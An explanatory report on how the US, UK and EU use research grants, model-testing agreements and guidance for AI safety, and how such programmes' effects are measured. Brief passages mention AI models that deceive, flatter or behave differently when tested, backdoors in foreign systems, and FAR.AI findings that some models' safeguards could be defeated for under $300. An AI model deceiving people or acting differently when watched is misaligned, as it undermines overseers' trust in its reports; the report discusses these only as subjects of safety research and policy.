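# Government research grants, model-testing partnerships and guidance for AI safety in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

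## The three instruments and the bodies that use them

AI safety policy aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Some of that policy is binding law, but governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union also try to influence AI without imposing requirements, by funding research, agreeing with companies to test AI models, and publishing recommended practices. The testing work took shape in 2023, when the UK and US governments each founded an institute to examine the most capable models.

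A policy instrument is a means by which a government tries to change what people or organisations do. The political scientist Evert Vedung sorted instruments into sticks (rules), carrots (money) and sermons (information). A research grant is a carrot and published guidance is a sermon. Testing agreements fit the scheme badly, because neither side commands the other and payment is not the purpose. The company gives access to a model, and the government provides testers, some of whom know things about weapons or cyberattacks that the company's staff do not.

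Most of this activity concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Developers use safeguards to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully, for example by training it to refuse some requests or running a second program that blocks harmful answers. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, including when nobody is checking. In the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, systemic risk means a risk that comes with the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely, with large effects on the European market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

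### What each instrument could do about one dangerous model

Suppose a company plans to release a newly trained model in two months, but its staff suspect the model could help attackers write malware, software that damages computers or steals data from them. Suppose also that no law forbids the release.

A government could respond with a research grant, which is public money for research that the applicant proposes, with no obligation to deliver a product to the funder. A university group might apply for money to study how models can recognise malicious coding requests, or to build software that finds and repairs security flaws before attackers reach them. The results would almost certainly arrive too late for this release, and the company could ignore them. But better defences would also help against other models, including those whose makers cooperate with no government. The US government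 considered this use of grants in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the head of the federal budget office 30 days to determine whether any grant programmes had money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection".

A grant differs from a public contract, under which the government specifies a service or product and pays for it. A government institute would use a contract, for example, to hire a security firm to build a simulated company network for testing an AI model.

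An evaluation agreement gives a government body access to a developer's model for testing. Testing before release, called pre-deployment testing, matters most in the malware case. Government testers might ask two groups of programmers to attempt the same task, one with the model and one without. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, or how much the model improves people's performance. The testers might also set the model to break into a simulated network by itself, and try to persuade it to do things it is meant to refuse. They would then report to the company, which could strengthen its safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead unchanged. The agreement by itself gives the government no power to block the release. Testing can also continue after the release. US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for assessments both before and after deployment,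 according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Guidance consists of published recommendations that carry no penalty of their own. In the example, it might explain how to design the comparison between programmers, how to judge whether the result is due to chance, and what to do if the model attacks a real computer during a test. One document can reach every developer, including those that have signed no agreement, but the company could ignore it. NIST, the US agency for measurement and technical standards, has drafted guidance on this subject, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027.

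Guidance can have legal effect if a customer writes it into a contract or a court treats it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. EU law explicitly lets a provider rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that it meets binding duties.

Licensing, liability and bans differ because the company cannot decline them. Under a licensing system, it would need official permission to train or release the model. Liability would not restrict the release but would let victims of the malware claim compensation, and the prospect of paying might make the company more careful. A ban would make it unlawful to build or release a model with the dangerous ability.

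American politicians proposed several binding measures in 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A milder draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk assessments and retain a licensed outside auditor, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These developers would not need permission to release their models.

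Governments can also make testing compulsory. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The technical work under such a mandate might look much like what government testers do now. An evaluation agreement is a separate instrument because the developer consents to it, and can therefore withdraw or limit what the testers see.

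The instruments also depend on one another. A grant may pay for a new way to measure uplift, government testers may try it on an unreleased model, and the agency may then recommend it to everyone. If the research is weak, the testing and guidance based on it will be weak too.

### Who may fund, test, publish and order

Two agencies do most of this work in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate AI companies. *Super intelligence*, NIST's main page on the subject, describes the agency's guidelines and the international standards it supports as voluntary.

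The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), founded as the US AI Safety Institute, is mainly responsible for model testing at NIST. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors, which are hidden means of controlling a system or making it misbehave. The centre can test open-weight models without anyone's consent, because their developers publish the numerical parameters that make them run and anyone can download them. It has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The centre is also responsible for guarding against "burdensome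 and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is an independent federal agency that pays for research and education, much of it at universities. NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's investment in AI at over $700 million a year. That figure covers everything from basic computer science to workforce training, so it does not show how much the agency spends on safety. NSF also supports the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers and students access to computing power and data they could not otherwise afford.

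In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models with their developers' consent and also funds outside researchers who work on safety. It publishes research and testing tools. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the country's largest public funder of research and operates through nine councils, most of which cover a group of academic disciplines. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is smaller and takes more risk. Its programme directors choose ambitious technical goals and pay universities, companies and others to pursue them, knowing that many projects will fail.

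The European AI Office has powers that these other bodies lack. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, the Commission's powers include evaluating these models, requesting information and measures from their providers, and applying sanctions. The office has more than 125 staff and six units, only one of which is titled "AI Safety". Other units promote research and the use of AI in European industry.

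| Body | May fund | May test | May publish | May order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (US) | Some research and industry programmes | AI systems and the methods for measuring them | Voluntary guidelines | Nothing from AI developers |
| CAISSI (US, within NIST) | Not a grant-making body in the main | Models that developers share, and models open to everyone | Assessments and recommended practices | Nothing |
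| NSF (US) | Research, training and shared computing | No role in testing companies' models | Calls for proposals and funding rules | Only conditions on its own grants |
| AISI (UK) | Outside research on AI safety and security | Models that developers share, and models open to everyone | Findings, methods and software for testing | Only conditions on its own grants |
| UKRI (UK) | Research and business innovation | No role in testing companies' models | Calls for proposals and funding rules | Only conditions on its own grants |
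| ARIA (UK) | High-risk research | No role in testing companies' models | Programme plans and calls for proposals | Only conditions on its own awards |
| AI Office (EU) | Supports EU programmes for AI research and uptake | General-purpose models, under legal powers | Codes of practice and guidelines | Information and corrective measures, with fines behind them |

### Foundings, renamings and legal status

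In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned its taskforce on frontier AI into the AI Safety Institute. The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute, at NIST, in the same week. The European Commission set up the AI Office early in 2024, and the AI Act came into force that August.

Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised crime and threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to help develop chemical or biological weapons. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows science and innovation policy, the department also revised the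 centre's tasks so that it would serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research.

Lutnick could do this without a vote in Congress because no statute had created the institute. The centre still lacked formal authorisation in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Similarly, AISI is part of a government department and was not set up by an Act of Parliament. The grant funders have a firmer legal basis. Congress created NSF by statute in 1950, and Parliament legislated for UKRI in 2017 and ARIA in 2022. A Commission decision created the AI Office, but its powers over companies come from the AI Act, and only new legislation can remove them.

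Several American lawmakers want to establish the centre in law. In February 2026 Senators Todd Young and Cantwell revived a bill that would authorise it to develop voluntary standards with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee voted unanimously for a similar measure in June. That bill would have renamed the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but neither bill would make its standards mandatory.

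CAISI took its present name, CAISSI, after President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September 2026. The order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The centre's work seems to have changed much less than its name. The tasks that SSTI reported in 2025 appear almost word for word on the centre's current official page, with "SI" replacing "AI".

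The order's term "Super Intelligence" (SI) covers everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, whereas researchers and AI companies generally use "superintelligence", in one word, for a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds human abilities. As Giella notes, the statute defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. A simple program that predicts equipment failures could therefore count as SI. NIST's phrase "SI-driven uplift" means the help that people get from AI models, including those on sale today.

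Statutes still use the term "artificial intelligence". The order to call it "super intelligence" left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?*, a commentary for the privacy and AI governance association IAPP. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate, Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

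Federal agencies were still using both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" (SI) in December 2026. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but Giella found "AI" in half of the 12 project listings from the department's Office of Science. NIST's page for the renamed centre has news under the heading "CAISI Assessment". Anyone looking for American work on AI safety has to search for both AI and SI, and for the testing centre under at least three names.

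## How the effect of a public programme is measured

A grant, a testing agreement or a guideline has an effect only if something turns out differently because of it. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Economists and government analysts have worked on this problem for decades, mostly in fields such as medicine and energy. They call this work programme evaluation, which is different from the evaluations of AI models that AISI and CAISI carry out.

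Inputs are the resources a programme uses, such as money and staff. Outputs are what those resources directly produce, such as published papers or completed model tests. Outcomes are changes in the wider world, such as a developer repairing a weakness in its safeguards. Impact is the part of an outcome that the programme caused. If a government institute tests a model and reports a weakness that the developer was already about to repair, the test is an output and the repair is an outcome, but the impact is close to zero.

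The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the programme, and deadweight is the rest. Displacement occurs when a programme gets its results by drawing people or money away from similar work. Attribution means establishing that the programme, rather than some other event at about the same time, caused an observed change.

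The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance on evaluation for British officials, divides a full assessment into three parts. A process evaluation examines how officials ran the programme, an impact evaluation estimates what it changed, and a value-for-money evaluation compares its benefits with its costs. A funder that paid every grant on time could pass the process evaluation even if the grants had no effect.

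### The price of an additional project

Suppose a government makes 100 grants of £400,000 for AI safety research, at a total cost of £40 million. Its annual report would probably mention 100 projects, but only 55 of them are additional. A foundation or a university would have funded 35 of them anyway, so those are deadweight. Another 10 displaced equally useful safety work, which researchers abandoned to take the grants. The cost per additional project is £40 million divided by 55, or about £727,000, which is nearly twice the size of a grant.

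The cost per additional project depends heavily on the deadweight, meaning the number of funded projects that would have gone ahead without the grant. This is also the hardest number to find out. If 60 of 90 projects would have gone ahead anyway, only 30 would be additional, and each would have cost about £1.3 million. Applicants' own accounts are unreliable because they have a strong incentive to tell a funder that they needed its money.

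A project is partly additional if it would have gone ahead without the grant, but two years later or with half the staff. The £14 million that went to the 35 deadweight projects may also have done some good, because a foundation that no longer has to pay for them can spend its money on something else. If it funds more safety research, the programme has produced additional work that won't appear in its list of grants. Spending on malaria nets might benefit the public but wouldn't advance AI safety. The calculation also doesn't measure quality, and would give the same result if all 55 additional projects were useless.

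Officials sometimes report how much private money a programme attracts, which is easier to count than how much it adds to what would have been spent anyway. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the British science secretary, Liz Kendall (2025), described a UKRI programme that aims to bring in £1.5 billion of private spending for £500 million of public money. Some of the companies involved might have spent the same amount on research without the programme. It would therefore add at most £3 of private spending for each public pound, unless it also encourages uncounted spending.

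### Comparing winners with losers

Comparing applicants who won grants with those who did not can give a misleading estimate of the counterfactual, because funders try to choose the strongest applicants, who would probably have done better even without a grant. The National Academies' *The Impact of the DOE SBIR/STTR Programs*, an assessment of American grants to small energy firms, calls this the "picking winners" challenge. It also affects comparisons with firms that never applied. Kendall's letter cites evidence that in the six years after a business received its first research grant, its employment grew by 21% and its turnover by 23% relative to similar firms without support. But firms that look similar in the data can still differ in ambition, which may be why some of them sought a grant.

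One solution, called a regression discontinuity design, is to compare only the applicants just above and just below the funding line. If reviewers rank 11 proposals and the money runs out after the second, the second and third proposals are probably of similar quality, and a large difference in what the two applicants do afterwards is probably due to the grant. The analyst pools many such competitions and adjusts for rank.

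In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) applied this method to the Small Business Innovation Research programme at the US Department of Energy. The programme was especially well suited to it because officials ranked the firms in each competition without knowing how many would receive money, so they could not deliberately place a favoured firm just above the cutoff. An early-stage award, worth up to $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reports an increase from 10 to 19 percent.

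For a later report to the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, Howell (2019) studied more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. Howell estimated that the early award led firms to have about 19 percent more employees and 15 percent more revenue than they would have had otherwise. The effect on patents is less certain. Howell estimated an increase of about 250 percent in patents weighted by how often later patents cite them, while the National Academies cite an increase of "at least 30 percent" from the 2017 article. Both figures suggest a real effect, but the estimated cost per patent would differ greatly depending on which one was used.

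The programme's larger awards, of up to $1 million, had no statistically significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. Too few firms competed for them to compare those just above and just below the funding line, so Howell compared winners and losers directly. That method tends to overstate a grant's effect, which makes the lack of a significant effect more convincing. The early award's effect on patents shrank by 20 percent with each award a firm had previously won. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER overview of this research, Howell concludes that awards to larger firms that win many of them seem to replace private investment with public money. A funder that repeatedly chooses the same reliable applicants may therefore be paying for a good deal of work that would have happened anyway.

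Grants to academic researchers have produced smaller measured effects. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, between 1980 and 2000. Winning a grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren explain that researchers compete in a market with several funders, so many who do not get NIH money find support elsewhere.

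The study's figure of one paper for $1.7 million measures what a grant does for the person who wins it, which may be much less than what the whole funding budget does for science. When an unsuccessful applicant gets money from a foundation, somebody else goes without it, and the comparison doesn't count the papers that person would have written. The same problem would arise in AI safety, where researchers can also seek money from foundations and companies.

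Comparisons around the funding line also measure a grant's effect only on borderline applicants. The effect may be larger for an outstanding team, which might achieve more with the money, or smaller, because such a team might find another funder more easily.

### Lotteries, windfalls and delays

A lottery among good proposals gives a cleaner comparison between winning and losing applicants, because only chance separates them. Funders seldom draw lots among all applicants. For its small grants, the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has assessors decide which applications are good enough and then chooses among those at random. It introduced this method in 2022, partly to reduce the assessors' work.

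New Zealand's Health Research Council began a similar scheme in 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 of its shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39. The result is compatible with winners publishing a third fewer papers or nearly 40% more, a range that includes Jacob and Lefgren's 7%. Philip Clarke, who co-wrote the study, called the results inconclusive in a summary from HERC, the health economics centre at Oxford. Random allocation removes bias, but a lottery with 88 people is too small to detect a modest effect, and most AI safety programmes would face the same difficulty.

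Counting papers may also be the wrong test of a programme that pays for risky ideas, as ARIA does. Austria's 1000 Ideas programme chooses projects partly by lottery and awards grants of €50,000 to €175,000. *Funding high-risk research*, an account by Vingre, one of the programme's evaluators, reports that about a quarter of recipients said their projects had failed to meet their original objectives. Some of these projects still led to new methods or collaborations, which monitoring systems rarely record. Citations to the funded work varied more widely than citations to work funded by Austria's conventional grants. An average would hide this spread, which matters to a funder hoping for one great success among many failures.

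Funding rules can unintentionally distribute some money almost at random. At the NIH, a committee of specialists in a scientific field, such as cell signalling, scores each application. An institute responsible for a disease, such as cancer, then funds applications according to how they ranked within their own committees. Two areas of research with equally good applications can receive different amounts of money because of how the institute's other applications ranked. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, compared areas that had received extra money this way with similar areas that had not. They linked grants to the papers they supported, and the papers to company patents that cited them. They also counted related patents that did not cite NIH research, so that any fall in private work would show up in the total.

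Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) estimated that every extra $10 million of NIH funding produced a net gain of 2.7 company patents. According to the earlier working paper, half of the resulting patents concerned diseases other than the one the funding was meant for, so a count limited to the intended disease would have missed them. AI safety research could also prove useful outside the area it was funded for, but it has no equivalent of the patent, a dated legal record that companies have an incentive to file. Many of its important effects, such as a change in how a laboratory trains its models, may never be recorded publicly.

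Evaluators can also compare groups that a programme reaches at different times. If it reaches one group of universities this year and another next year, the group still waiting shows roughly what would have happened without the programme. Delays in funding can allow a similar comparison. One study described in the Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* examined the later employment of people who worked on NIH grants that the agency renewed at least 30 days late. These designs fail if something else affects the groups differently during the wait, or if the groups were already changing in different ways.

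Funding cuts can also show what a programme does. Howell's NBER overview describes research on staff at 22 American universities that lost federal funding. A cut nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech company. It doubled the chance of being named as an inventor on a patent, partly because companies replaced the government's money and had more interest in owning the results. The public therefore lost access to some of the findings, which analysts would have missed if they had classed these projects as deadweight because they continued without federal money.

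### When only a few companies are involved

Only a few companies build frontier models. No government has chosen at random which of them to test, and the companies differ too much for one to serve as a comparison for another. Analysts therefore have to use weaker research designs to study testing agreements and voluntary guidance.

The simplest way to measure a programme's effect is to compare conditions before and after the programme. AISI has measured how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an estimated forty-fold improvement, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. Those safeguards became harder to break, but this comparison can't establish that government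 testing was responsible, because developers also have their own safety staff, outside testers and customers who want secure products.

Analysts can look for the cause of a single decision by following it through documents, a method called process tracing. Imagine that a company strengthens a filter a week after government testers report a flaw in it. If the company's engineers began the work before the report arrived, the report cannot have prompted it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this kind of check a hoop test, which a claim must pass to remain plausible, though passing does not prove it. An internal message in which an engineer proposes the change and cites the testers' finding would be much stronger evidence, which Van Evera called a smoking gun. Outsiders rarely see such messages, and a company can choose which ones to release. Analysts also cannot tell from one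 case, however well documented, how often testing has the same result.

A third approach is to score what companies disclose. Researchers list expected practices, search public documents for evidence of each one and give every company a mark, as one team did for the commitments that AI companies made to the White House. The method can cover many companies with few resources, and others can repeat it. But it measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little can score worse than a careless one with good documents. A high score also does not show that the company adopted a practice because a government recommended it.

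Testers could better estimate what a developer would have released without their test by asking it, before the test begins, to record which safeguards it intends to release and which flaws it already knows about. Comparing the released model with that record would avoid crediting the test with repairs that were already under way. The differences would still include changes that the developer's own staff made in the meantime.

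### What official rules require

Official rules leave governments considerable freedom over whether to measure a programme's effect. Under the Magenta Book, all British policies, programmes and projects should undergo "proportionate evaluation", so a small scheme may need only basic monitoring. The only evaluations the book lists as mandatory are certain reviews of regulations and those required by legislation on international development. A research programme or a testing institute falls outside both categories. The UK government has tightened its requirements for major projects, according to its *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan*.

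UKRI systematically commissions evaluations only of projects or programmes worth more than £20 million, according to *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), a study by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The invented £40 million programme would qualify if UKRI ran it. UKRI publishes its evaluations, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) records them in a government registry.

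In the United States, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act) requires large federal agencies to appoint an evaluation officer, set out the questions they hope to answer over several years and publish an annual plan of significant evaluations. It covers NSF and the Department of Commerce, which contains NIST and CAISI. But the agencies largely decide which programmes are significant, and the Act does not require an impact evaluation of each one.

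EU financial rules require programmes that involve significant spending to be evaluated in proportion to their size. The Commission normally judges effectiveness, efficiency, relevance, coherence with other policies and "EU added value", which means what the Union achieved beyond what its member states would have achieved alone. This last criterion is a form of additionality, but the comparison is with national action rather than with no programme at all. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, must have an interim and a final evaluation.

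No impact evaluation of AISI appears to be public, and the British government does not seem to have promised one. In November 2026, the National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* list of recent and planned work included nothing on the institute. Kendall's letter lists patents, publications, citations, private investment, productivity and jobs as possible measures of DSIT's research programmes, but none of these would show whether an accident had been prevented. AISI's director, Beaumont, describes the institute's achievements in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), but an institute's own account cannot replace an estimate of what would have happened without it.

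The EU has made a firmer commitment through the AI Act, which, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 how the AI Office is functioning and whether its powers and resources are sufficient. The Commission could meet this requirement with a process evaluation alone, which would not measure how much safer the office has made any model.

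## Research grants: the case for public money and its limits

The usual case for public research grants comes from the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, who argued around 1960 that companies invest too little in basic research because a company that makes a discovery can seldom keep all the benefits. Applied to AI safety, the argument has four premises: knowledge about safety benefits people who did not pay for it, companies therefore fund too little of it, researchers outside the companies could do more, and public funders can tell which proposals are worth the money.

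### Knowledge that others can use

Published safety research is often what economists call a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and its owner cannot easily withhold it from people who do not pay. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines how 192 language models performed on eight safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It uses a statistical method, also used in school examinations, to estimate how much each question reveals about a model. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to score a model, which cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99 percent. AISI has published the work, so developers that contributed nothing to it can use it.

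Suppose a method like this costs £1 million to develop and would save each of five developers £400,000. Together they would save £2 million, but no developer would recover the cost if it paid for the method alone. They could split the cost, though each would do better still if the other four paid it. A government can solve this problem by paying for the work and publishing the result. But governments are also tempted to let others pay, because a method developed with British money also helps developers in the United States and China.

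Some safety knowledge is much less public. A fix for one company's filter may depend on code that outsiders never see. The company then gets most of the benefit, so it has good reason to pay for the fix.

Publishing a defence also doesn't ensure that anyone adopts it. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured what an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted its attempts, while the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting entirely of defences that other developers already used. The companies with weaker safeguards may not have known exactly how their rivals' defences worked, but they do not seem to have needed a scientific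 discovery to improve their own. Research grants can do little when a developer neglects known defences.

### What companies already pay for

AI companies already employ many safety researchers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists many safety papers from OpenAI. It also lists teams at Google DeepMind that work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and on using AI to help people supervise AI. Companies publish much of this work, even though their competitors can read it. They want customers to trust their products and want to attract scientists who care about safety.

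Companies fund some safety research, but it is hard to establish whether they fund too little, because nobody knows the right amount. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, from an international scientific meeting in May 2026, aims to encourage private and public investment so that safety research keeps pace with AI's capabilities. It reports that revenue from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year. That growth makes safety research more urgent, but it also means that the companies can afford to fund more of it, so it supports making them pay as much as it supports public grants.

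The case for public money is strongest where companies have a reason to avoid the research. A developer gains little by paying for a comparison that may rank its own model last, or for a study that may show it should delay a release.

Another objection is that some safety research makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and became a standard way of making chatbots useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested how well AI models judge proposals for safety research, led to a similar dispute. It came out of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One reader objected online that Anthropic could use such a test to improve its models' research judgement in general. One of the test's creators replied that training a model on one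 such task does not seem to help much with others, or models would already be much stronger. The creator conceded that this could change, but expected safety researchers to use the work much more than people trying to make models more capable would.

This objection also bears on additionality, since companies have the most reason to fund safety research that makes their products more useful. A public funder could avoid both problems by funding only work with no commercial value, but this would exclude some of the methods most likely to be used, because developers are less likely to adopt a safety method that makes their models worse.

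### People, computing power and time

More money will achieve little if there is nobody to hire. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also describes human researchers as slow and scarce. If they are right, part of a sudden increase in grants would go to raising salaries and moving the same people between employers. Grants can also enlarge the field by paying for doctoral students or for scientists who want to move into it, but that takes years.

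Some suitable people work outside the companies. Baig and colleagues recruited ten from a research fellowship and an independent research centre. The recruits had six months to four years of experience in AI safety. A funder could find such people, but many would need guidance from senior researchers, who are probably scarcer.

An ordinary research grant could cover the computing needed for some kinds of AI safety research. Baig and colleagues collected 93 project proposals by researchers at Anthropic, AISI and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Each project was meant to take one or two people four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing, or up to $60,000 in total. A grant alone would not give researchers access to an unreleased model, or to a company's records of how it trained one.

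Grants are also slow. When the private foundation Open Philanthropy called for research on testing AI capabilities, it quoted a warning from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that companies were deploying models "faster than their risks can be evaluated". The foundation planned to give $200,000 to $5 million to projects lasting six months to two years. A study of one model's weaknesses could easily be out of date before such a project ended.

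One remedy is to fund research on questions that will outlast any particular model, such as how to detect whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Another is to make small grants quickly. By April 2026 BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, had made 77 rapid grants totalling just over $50,000. The average grant was about $650, which is enough for a small experiment but not for a salary.

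### Choosing between proposals

Even with enough researchers and computing power, a funder has to pick the right projects. The TASTE study gives an idea of how reliably experts can do this. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals answering 45 questions about AI safety. Four researchers then scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

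Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers in the other pair agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised judgements. It reached 68% only for revised judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and estimated that other researchers would agree 77% of the time on these pairs.

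Better procedures could remove some of the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. But more careful reading would not settle the 23% of cases in which the researchers had different expectations about the science, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, or a further 21% in which they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

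The final test left out proposals of similar quality, which are the hardest for a funding panel to choose between, so the 77% is probably too optimistic for decisions near the funding line. On the other hand, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and one AI model had written them all. Real applications may differ more in quality, and reviewers can also consider applicants' past work. The study did not test which proposals would have led to better research, so agreement does not show that the experts were right. A cautious funder could ask reviewers how confident they are, fund the proposals that confident reviewers clearly prefer, and draw lots among the other good ones, much as the British Academy does.

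AI models are not yet a good substitute for the panel. The best model in the original study, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, and hardly any of the others did clearly better than guessing. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The study used only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too large to rank the models reliably.

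The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, because the experts whose choices set the standard had talked to a colleague first, while each model judged alone. In the online discussion, one of the test's creators accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other.

AI may also make the panel's job harder by making polished applications easy to write. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six models with papers that human researchers went on to publish. Experts who judged them without knowing which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. Reviewers who treat clear writing as a sign of a promising project may therefore choose weaker projects.

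### When AI systems do the research

Models that are poor judges of proposals can still do some kinds of safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a way to retrain the small model, train it for about half an hour on one chip and send the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

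For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

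The contest favoured the agents. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, so they do not seem to have needed an expert to suggest a promising approach.

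They were also cheap. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while running an agent cost about $4 an hour. In an earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the cost was $22 an hour, including model training. At that rate, $60,000 would buy more than 2,700 hours of automated research, compared with 400 hours of a person's time. But an hour of automated research is not worth an hour of a person's time in every kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

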